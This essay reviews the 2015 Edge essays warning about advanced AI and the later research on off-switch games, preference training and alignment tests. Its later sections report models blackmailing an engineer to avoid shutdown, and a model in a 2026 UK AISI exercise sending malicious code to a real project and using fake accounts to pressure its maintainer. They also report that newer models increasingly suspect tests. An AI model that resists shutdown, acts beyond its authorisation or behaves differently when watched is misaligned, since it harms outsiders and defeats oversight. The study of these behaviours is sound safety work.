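# Warnings about advanced AI in Edge's 2015 essays, and what happened next

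## What the 2015 essays warned of and asked for

Edge.org is a website where the New York literary agent John Brockman gathers essays and conversations by scientists, philosophers and artists. Once a year, Brockman put a single question to his circle and posted the short answers. His January 2015 question gave Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) its title. The collection contains 186 responses, about 131,500 words in all, which cover consciousness, jobs, emotion and human nature. In a minority of them, the warning essays, contributors said that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and asked for research or precautions right away.

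Brockman's prompt leaned towards the dangers of AI. He took the word "superintelligence", meaning an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and suggested that such systems could pose "existential risks", threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. He also quoted the title of a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, *Our Final Hour*, and a recent remark by Stephen Hawking that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He then asked whether AIs would expect civil rights, and what kind of government they would choose for us. Most of those who answered did not share the alarm, even though they had just read about extinction in the prompt.

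The answers came out as a book later that year, *What to Think About Machines That Think*. The Marginalian (2015) counted 192 contributors. This is higher than 186, probably because several essays have more than one author. Many titles changed for the book. Jaan Tallinn's online essay *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*, for instance, became "We Need to Do Our Homework", according to *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a guide by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI.

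*AIをどう見るか* ("How do we see AI?"), a study by 公文 and 羽木 (2016) for the Japanese think tank NIRA, sorted all 192 contributors by their views, counting people with several specialisms once for each. The researchers judged 35% optimistic about AI's effects on society, 24% neutral and 13% pessimistic. Contributors were split much more evenly on what to do about it, with 34% for pressing ahead and 31% for caution. Only 15% pictured superintelligence. The 13% is not the share of essays that warned about AI, because the researchers put Bostrom among the neutrals and Steve Omohundro, who wrote about machines resisting being switched off, among the optimists. They also did not check their labels with the contributors. The study does support the view that few contributors feared catastrophe, though many favoured caution.

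Some contributors rejected the fear. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI excerpts, called worries about runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded" and compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. The physicist Freeman Dyson did not believe thinking machines were likely in the foreseeable future. Arikha (2015), a fellow of the Warburg Institute in London, doubted that anyone could replicate an embodied, emotional being.

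### The meeting and the open letter

Bostrom had set out the danger at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and several of the warning essays draw on his work. Also in 2014, Tallinn, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce risks from powerful technology. Its first big event took place in San Juan just before the Edge essays appeared. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting ran from 2 to 5 January, with money and organisational help from Tallinn, the institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The organisers admitted no press and forbade participants to share one another's remarks without permission. Sessions covered AI and jobs, the law, how and when people might build human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", a runaway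 process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones.

The group photograph shows nearly everyone who wrote a warning essay. It includes Tegmark, Tallinn, Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Thomas Dietterich, Sam Harris and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, but not Rees or Omohundro.

The meeting produced an open letter. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and thousands more followed. In mild terms, the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter itself doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so a signature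 is evidence of very little beyond support for the research. This helps to explain how Yudkowsky and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who wrote a sceptical Edge essay, could both sign it.

Omohundro (2015) recalled in *Edge Essay*, a post on his own site, that the contributors did not see one another's answers before submitting. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as independent, because Russell cites Omohundro and Bostrom, Yudkowsky cites Bostrom and Russell, and most of the group had just spent a long weekend together or were about to.

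### Intelligence does not supply the goal

The central argument is about where a machine's goals come from, and Russell's version is the clearest. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described in his essay for Edge what the field had been trying to build: machines that maximise expected utility. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, which an AI system then tries to make as high as possible. Written out, the system picks the action *a* with the largest value of

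EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome if the system takes that action, and U(*s*) is the outcome's score. Researchers had worked hard on P, by improving perception and prediction, and on fast ways of searching for the best *a*. U they took as given, from outside, as economists do.

Russell therefore distinguished being better at making decisions from making better decisions. If U is wrong, a more accurate P and a faster search only produce the wrong outcome more reliably. He used the standard example of a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paper clips, and which invents incredible technologies as it converts all the matter it can reach into them. People in the field would say that the decisions were excellent and the utility function was at fault. Russell replied that they would blame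 him if he behaved like that.

The argument up to this point is hard to dispute. It is less clear that a badly chosen goal would lead to disaster, and Russell discussed that step only briefly. He credited Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining why misaligned values are dangerous in increasingly capable machines, and why they might even cause "species-ending problems" once machines are more capable than people. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much harm a small error in a machine's goals might do as its capability grows. He was fairly hopeful that machines might learn human values by watching what people do, and gave five reasons.

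Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, reached the same conclusion through philosophy. In 1739 David Hume noticed that writers slide from statements about what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, applied this to machines, arguing that an agent's utility function contains information that its picture of the world does not. Any mind that prefers a galaxy of happy, varied civilisations to a galaxy of paper clips has a step somewhere in its workings that ranks the first above the second. One can describe a slightly different mind, equally good at predicting and planning, in which that step is reversed.

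This argument about possibility defeats the view that sufficiently clever machines must turn out good, and some contributors held something like that view. Among the essays that MIRI collects, Dirk Helbing expected thinking machines to arrive at ethical principles in time, perhaps better ones than ours. Alexander Wissner-Gross made the subtler case that a smart machine would avoid destructive acts whatever its goals, because such acts are hard to reverse and so narrow its future options. Omohundro started from the same idea, that some subgoals serve almost any goal, but concluded that machines would tend to grab resources and resist being turned off. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Edge reprints, accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That criticism applies to films about resentful robots but not to Yudkowsky, who said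 explicitly that resentment was not the worry.

Showing that a machine could have terrible goals does not show that it will, since programmers choose the goals. Yudkowsky answered that we get what we programmed, which may not be what we wanted, and that a method can look fine in early tests but fail once the system is smarter. If the first machine smarter than us is also powerful enough to settle what happens next, he wrote, "we may have to get it right the first time". That claim depends on one early system gaining a decisive lead, which he assumed more than he argued for in the essay. He also acknowledged that the AI of 2015 was too weak to show most of the problems he foresaw, so nobody could test a proposed solution.

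Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, was less certain than either. He expected machines to overtake human thinking one day and thought the result could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen. In his view, the odds depended mostly on how hard it is to keep a superintelligence doing what people intend, which is called the control problem. Recent work suggested that the problem was harder than one might have supposed, but he allowed that there could be an easy solution, or that things might work out with no special effort.

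### Tegmark's eight bad arguments

Tegmark (2015) devoted most of *Let's Get Prepared!* to answering objections. He had come straight from Puerto Rico and complained that a "cacophony of ill-informed views", eight of which he listed, was drowning out the call for research.

1. Scaremongering. Fear sells, and journalists cannot seem to write about AI without a picture of an armed robot. Within a day, media outlets were describing the open letter as "apocalyptic".
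2. "It's impossible." A brain is quarks and electrons arranged to act as a powerful computer, and no law of physics forbids a more intelligent arrangement.
3. "It won't happen in our lifetime." Nobody knows the probability, but most AI researchers at the conference put it above 50%.
4. "Machines can't control humans." Humans control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. If we stop being the smartest, we might also lose control.
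5. "Machines don't have goals." Programmers give many AI systems goals, and build them to reach those goals as effectively as possible.
6. "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent." Tegmark agreed. But people who build a hydroelectric dam do not hate the ants whose anthill they flood.
7. "Humans deserve to be replaced." Ask any parent how they would feel about a machine replacing their child, and whether they would like a say.
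8. "AI worriers don't understand how computers work." Someone mentioned this claim at the conference, and the assembled AI researchers laughed hard.

The answers on Tegmark's list are uneven. Laughter in a room is evidence only about the people in it, and so is a show of opinion among people who chose to attend a meeting on this subject. The point about physics rebuts the claim that intelligent machines are impossible, but not the better sceptical arguments. Brooks, who did not claim that such machines break a law of nature, argued that people see a program perform one task well and wrongly credit it with the broad competence a person would need for that task. Tegmark's list does not address this argument.

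The case for danger rests on two ideas, that intelligence brings control (the tiger) and that indifference is enough to do harm (the anthill). Norvig disputed the first. In his essay, which MIRI also excerpts, he complained that talk of an intelligence explosion "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. He had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster would have failed too. That is a fair point about politics, but it shows only that some problems can't be solved by more thinking, and escaping human control might not be one of them.

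### The trouble with an obedient machine

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer, thought there would be trouble even if machines had the right goals. In *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), he asked readers to suppose that someone builds a superhuman AI that behaves exactly as intended and does the drudgery and most of the intellectual work. No law of economics guarantees that people will still find jobs. Unless the AI's owners immediately use the new wealth for everyone's benefit, a few people become unimaginably rich and the rest are "free to starve".

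The second danger is war, because such a machine could fight with unprecedented power, both on the ground and in computer networks. Harris asked what Russia or China would do on learning that a Silicon Valley company was about to finish one, and thought that even a rumour might start a conflict. Omohundro (2015), in *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, worried about a slower version of this danger that was already under way. He listed the autonomous missiles, drones, trading systems and cyber defences that had arrived in 2014, and expected competition to push people into deploying such systems too soon.

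Neither argument depends on the machine being rebellious or even conscious. Both rest on familiar facts about ownership and rivalry, which makes them easier to accept than the paper-clip scenario. Alignment research doesn't address either danger, and solving Russell's problem would give Harris's lucky few the obedient machine he describes.

Harris did not expect such a system to obey people. He imagined one no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but running a million times faster, so that it did about 20,000 years of their work in a week, and asked why it would remain content to take direction. He also asked whose values it should have, if people could give it values at all, and pictured ten young men in a room, drinking Red Bull and wondering whether to flip a switch. Given how alarmed he was, he asked for very little. He wanted the people closest to the work to take the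 most responsibility for anticipating its dangers, and everyone to start thinking about the problem now.

### Where to put the brakes

Dietterich, then president of the main American association of AI researchers, was the most practical of the group. He disliked the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, as though AI researchers were piling up some dangerous "Smartonium". An intelligence explosion would not happen by accident, he argued. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, set out four things a system would have to do, over and over:

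- run experiments on the world, since reasoning alone rarely extends knowledge;
- discover new structure that makes hard computing problems easier, because, as computer scientists then understood it, the cost of solving many of them grows exponentially with their size;
- design and build new computing devices and algorithms that exploit those discoveries;
- give the new devices the autonomy and resources to repeat the whole process themselves.

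He thought the experiments and the automated design were already feasible, and few people in his field would claim to have found every computational shortcut. He knew of no system that had given autonomy and resources to the systems it created, and he wanted people to control that step. Regulating the design research was another option, but he thought the rules would be hard to enforce. He wrote that limiting what a new system may use is easy, and that engineers do it every day when they test things. He thought a devious machine persuading people to give it more resources was great science fiction.

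This is a good account of what an engineer can do, but not of whether a company racing its competitors would do it. On that question, Harris and Omohundro made the more worrying arguments. Dietterich's rule that we "must not grant autonomy to systems that we do not understand" works only as long as everyone who could break it chooses not to.

Omohundro wanted barriers that do not depend on restraint. He flatly denied that AI would become impossible to control, as some people feared, because every machine has to obey physics and mathematics. He cited a calculation that a computer the size of the universe, running since the Big Bang, could not find a 500-bit hard cryptographic key. So he asked for software that people can prove correct and secure, and for infrastructure built on it to detect and control harmful systems. He said recent hacks had shown existing systems to be "woefully inadequate".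 His inference from cryptography to control is a little hasty, since unbreakable cryptography protects only the systems that use it, and people sometimes give away their keys. He also wanted law and economics to reward good behaviour by machines, as they do for people.

Tallinn (2015), a founding engineer of Skype, held up the Manhattan Project as a model in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions*. He recalled that its scientists wrote a report, LA-602, on whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He called it the first piece of existential risk research and dated it six months before the first nuclear test. That date looks wrong, since the test was in July 1945 and Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946. His point still holds, because physicists had done calculations before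 the test.

The analogy has a deeper weakness. The physicists could calculate that such a reaction would always lose more energy than it released. Nobody in 2015 had a comparable calculation for a machine's goals, and by Yudkowsky's account nobody could run the experiment either. Tallinn partly conceded this when he wrote that people have poor intuitions about non-human minds, and that AI is a "meta-technology" which can itself develop further technologies. He was encouraged that sober analysis of genetic engineering and synthetic viruses had led to treaties and protocols. He asked for at least as much care with AI, and for more safety research.

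### Rees and the DeepMind founders

Rees (2015) only partly fits this group. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, he agreed that AI already needed guidelines to promote "responsible innovation", as synthetic biology does. Like Tegmark, he saw risks, wondering whether robots would stay docile and imagining a "hyper-computer" that gets into the internet and treats humans as an encumbrance. But most of the essay is about the next few billion years, in which he expected machines to succeed us, leave the Earth and understand the universe far better than we can, with human thought only a brief precursor. He described this calmly and never called it a disaster. Tegmark wanted parents to have a say before machines replaced their children, whereas Rees thought evolution was heading towards that replacement and wanted guidelines for the transition.

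The founders of DeepMind, which Google owned by then, gave the mildest warning. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) said they had long argued for taking the safety and ethics of AI very seriously. They described no catastrophe, and attributed the doomsday images in the press partly to Hollywood. They thought human-level AI was not imminent, so researchers would have time to deal with "many subtle safety and ethical questions". All three were building the technology and sat on the organising committee in Puerto Rico.

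None of these ten essays asked for a halt to AI development, though 公文 and 羽木 record that view elsewhere in the collection. None proposed a licence or a regulator. The MIT neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio suggested constant monitoring, perhaps by an independent multinational body, and said in the same essay that he was not afraid of thinking machines.

| Request | Who made it | What they had in mind |
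|---|---|---|
| Research | Russell, Yudkowsky, Tegmark, Tallinn, Bostrom | Technical work on giving AI the right goals and keeping it under control, starting now |
| Recruitment | Bostrom | Top minds in mathematics and theoretical computer science, maybe philosophy, in place before the problem becomes clear |
| Guidelines | Rees | "Responsible innovation", as in synthetic biology |
| Treaties | Tallinn, by analogy only | Care at least equal to that which produced treaties and protocols in other fields |
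| Limits on autonomy | Dietterich | Caps on the resources that automated designers can give to the systems they design |
| Secure infrastructure | Omohundro | Provably correct software, and ways to detect and control harmful systems |
| Legal frameworks | Omohundro | Laws and economic incentives that reward good behaviour by AI systems |
| Forethought by developers | Harris, Hassabis and colleagues | Builders who anticipate dangers and take safety and ethics seriously |

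## Theory, experiments and incidents: do AI systems pursue the wrong goals?

Researchers can now test some of what Yudkowsky had to leave untested in 2015. They have turned parts of the warning essays into mathematics, and they have watched AI systems misbehave in tests and, in a few cases, against real people on the internet. Their work bears on three claims:

- Russell thought that machines could learn human values by observing people.
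- Omohundro thought that almost any goal would give a machine reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.
- Yudkowsky thought that a training method could look fine while a system was weak and fail once it was strong.

### Watching people make coffee

Russell proposed that machines learn a utility function by observing people, because one chosen by hand may be chosen badly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each step, and the machine works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone behave and works out what reward function that person seems to be following. In Russell's example for Edge, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances.

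He did not expect this to be easy, because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values vary from place to place. But he gave five reasons for optimism:

1. There is plenty of data. Most of what people have written or filmed shows how humans act and, just as usefully, what they think of one another's actions.
2. Humans share many of their values, so machines can share what they learn about them.
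3. Companies have solid economic reasons to solve the problem, because household robots and self-driving cars will need much of the human value system.
4. Learning what people value does not seem harder in itself than learning how the rest of the world works.
5. A machine that starts out very unsure about human values, and is averse to risk, should talk to us at length and explore our literature and history before it does anything serious.

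In the slides for a later talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell listed only the data and the economic incentives.

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he explained two flaws in standard inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that adopts the reward function it infers from watching someone make coffee will want coffee for itself. That is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed goal of serving its owner and letting it learn what the owner wants. The second is that someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher. It would be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it practise, even if the first cups are undrinkable. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for such lessons, because the robot only watches.

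In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Russell's group at Berkeley therefore recast the problem as a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve such games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In the solutions to their larger problems, the human teaches, the robot recognises that it is being taught, and the human ends up better off. However, these results are calculations in which both the human and the robot are mathematical models.

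### Why a machine might care about its off switch

Omohundro used the term "rational drives" for subgoals that help achieve almost any goal. He expected machines to resist shutdown, gather computing power and money, and copy themselves, and to do so in harmful ways unless designers carefully built in human values.

Pagel (2015), an evolutionary biologist, disagreed in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*. He argued that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers "don't mind, much less worry, about being switched off". He made one exception for machines that had to compete for electricity or fuel and could change their own behaviour. These might become self-interested, but people would have to set that in motion.

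He is surely right that a computer does not inherit an animal's fear of death, but Omohundro's argument does not depend on that fear. Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would leave its off switch working. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

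Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Waiting: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth more because the human vetoes the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, the robot always does best to wait if the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

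Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This drops below 4 once *e* is more than 1/3, and the robot then calculates that it would serve the human better by ignoring them. Sometimes that is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

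A more confident robot tolerates less human error. If the chance that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so an error rate of only 2% is enough to make the robot go ahead without waiting. This is harmless if the robot has learned the right values, but a robot that is confidently wrong has the same incentive.

The 2016 analysis assumed a particular pattern of human error and a bell-shaped curve for the robot's beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both assumptions as unrealistic and covered any pattern of error and belief.

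These results apply to a machine of any intelligence, so they bear on far stronger systems in a way that tests of today's models cannot. They count against Pagel's argument, because a robot that is certain of its goal and has a fallible supervisor gains by disabling the switch, even though the calculation includes no wish to live. They also show that a goal-directed machine need not resist shutdown, but this result covers only machines that take the human's interests as their goal and remain unsure what those interests are. The proof doesn't show how to build such a machine or how to tell whether a given language model is one.

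### Ratings and written principles

The laboratories that built today's language models mostly used a different method. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which is a kind of observation and draws on the data Russell had in mind. People then compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developers adjust the first model until its answers get high predicted scores.

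Some developers also train models on written principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic describes the values it intends its Claude models to have, and admits that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

Russell's robot keeps treating what people do as evidence about what they want, which it does not fully know. Training on ratings reduces that evidence to a score and pushes the model to raise it, which brings back the problem that the score may be wrong. In his slides, Russell argued that a reward signal is a human action that carries information about the real reward, not the reward itself. A machine built on that idea would gain nothing by tampering with the signal, because it would only lose information. Training on ratings gives no such assurance. Written principles also differ from his plan, because developers state what they want instead of leaving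 the machine to find out.

Still, the first and fourth of his reasons look good. Models have learned a great deal about human values from text, and they usually behave accordingly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. For *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), Anthropic measured the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations.

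Expressing a value in conversation is easier than acting on it while trying to finish a job. As Yudkowsky argued, drawing on Hume, a machine can know what people want without wanting it too.

### Blackmail in a fictional office

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that placed models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas. Some did seriously harmful things, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample of the reasoning. A model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it had to prevent its decommissioning, which would end its ability to serve them. This is a clear example of what Omohundro called a rational drive.

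His explanation may still be wrong or incomplete. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the scenario for the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave in stories. In a related test, misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour. Neither the name nor the training should matter much if the model were simply working out what its goal required.

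An obvious objection is that such tests are contrived, and a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team has partly conceded it. Willison (2026) quotes them as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". A scenario designed to shock can still expose a real tendency, but it can't show how often that tendency appears in ordinary work. In a plainer setting, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

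Anthropic's attempt to train the blackmail away is more informative, because it bears on Yudkowsky's claim. He had imagined developers training an AI on examples of happy, smiling people, labelled as highly valuable. At first the AI makes people smile, and the method seems to work. Later, when it is clever enough to build things out of molecules, it fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. The examples fitted both "make people happy" and "make smiles", and the difference did not show until the AI was powerful.

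Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The average rate was 22%. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations only lowered the rate to 15%. The result was even worse when they chose the training examples by the score Anthropic used as a proxy for human ratings, probably because the score was unreliable in such situations. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%.

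They got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

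Training on scenarios that resembled the test improved the score but did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate audits, so a test score can be a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. This matches the first half of Yudkowsky's story, in which the method passes its tests without teaching what the developers meant. Training on the advice and the constitution documents did carry over to new situations, so the failure is not inevitable. But seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was gloomier, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

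None of this tests the prediction that more powerful AI systems would cause disaster. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, and they do not know whether their methods will keep working as models improve. They also wrote that current models are not yet capable enough for a failing like blackmail to be catastrophic.

### The attack on a stranger's project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with several models. The institute found that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting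 it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

The test conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately left internet access on and that Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs. Cyber Daily reports that the institute also admitted setting up the tasks wrongly, which left them with no apparent solution and pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with alignment training to leave outsiders alone. These facts help to explain the behaviour, but the incident was not staged like the blackmail scenario, because nobody had written the maintainer into the test.

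Mythos 5 had stated that the maintainer was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake caused the attack. They took the summary of its work that the model would have relied on just before the attack, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

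With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, but the model did not follow it in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on the wording of the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

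The models had learned the value well enough to state it, and Russell's fourth reason for optimism promised little more than that. But their behavior is a problem for his fifth reason, that an uncertain machine would check what people want before doing anything serious. The models did almost the opposite. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

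When Mythos 5 did argue that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. It treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof of a trap, and sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence even though the date was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped to finish the task, but say that their evidence for this is indirect. If they are right, the problem closely resembles Yudkowsky's smiley faces, with task completion in place of smiles.

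To find out whether the incident was a fluke, they also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target and outsiders the model was supposed to leave alone.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
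| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two scores of zero mean different things. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it saw practical difficulties, and its more capable successors went further. A developer who looked only at its score would have thought it was safe. This is the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's claim that a model's limited ability can hide a problem, though the gap in ability between these models is far smaller than the one he had in mind.

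Anthropic's later models are more capable than Opus 4.8 but almost never attacked. However, they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about this. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more freely than it would in a real setting, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

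Serious incidents seem to be rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which does not cover the UK case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system, and nothing else as severe. All four came from security exercises in which Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone, so the low rate is less reassuring than it looks. A count of past incidents is also a poor guide to how systems with greater abilities and more freedom to act will behave.

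Investigating such systems may also be harder. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and called it crucial to understanding the incident at all. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

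## Expert opinion: forecasts, surveys and signed statements

How much the misbehaviour of today's models matters depends partly on how soon far more capable ones arrive. In 2015 the people who warned about AI were wary of predicting when that would happen. Rees thought that people disagreed mainly about the speed of AI's progress, not its direction. He wrote that the cautious expected machines to take "centuries rather than decades" to surpass our distinctively human abilities, while others predicted great changes within a few decades.

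Bostrom thought there was so little information about when superintelligence would arrive that people should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates. He was more confident that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be quicker than the step from the AI of 2015 to human level. Yudkowsky said that being concerned about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon.

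In their Edge essay, the founders of DeepMind more bluntly rejected some people's view that human-level AI might be just around the corner, writing "It's not." They thought the remaining technical problems would take "a generation of talented researchers" with plenty of computing power to solve. Only Tegmark gave anything like a number, reporting that most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico put the odds above 50% that machines would match people on all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime".

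Among the sceptics, Dyson did not expect thinking machines in the foreseeable future, but added that he was often wrong. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, thought people were "grossly overestimating" what machines could do then and in the next few decades. He gave the example of a program that correctly labels a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. It could only roughly locate the baby in the picture, and a collage of baby parts could fool it. Deep learning had taken thirty years to develop from an older technique, and he said nobody knew how long the next advance would take.

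### Why prepare without a date?

Russell used a story from nuclear physics to answer people who thought AI would pose no danger for centuries. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atom, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day, Leo Szilárd thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction. Russell put the two events side by side in slides for a talk.

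The story is a good reason to distrust an expert who says "never", but a weaker reason to expect sudden danger, because Szilárd started with only an idea. He did not see uranium fission work as he needed until March 1939, and the first bomb came in 1945, so anyone who had taken him seriously at once would have had almost twelve years to prepare. The case is also hand-picked, and plenty of experts have confidently predicted breakthroughs that never came.

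Yudkowsky borrowed a better argument from Russell. If we received a radio signal from a more advanced alien civilisation saying that it would arrive in sixty years, people wouldn't ignore it, least of all parents. When to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the aliens arrive.

As a made-up example, suppose superintelligence is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, and making it safe takes 20 years of research. Researchers who start today have a 20% chance of finishing too late. If they wait 20 years, the chance is 40%. The average arrival date is 50 years away in both cases, so a distant best guess is not a good reason to wait if the guess is very uncertain.

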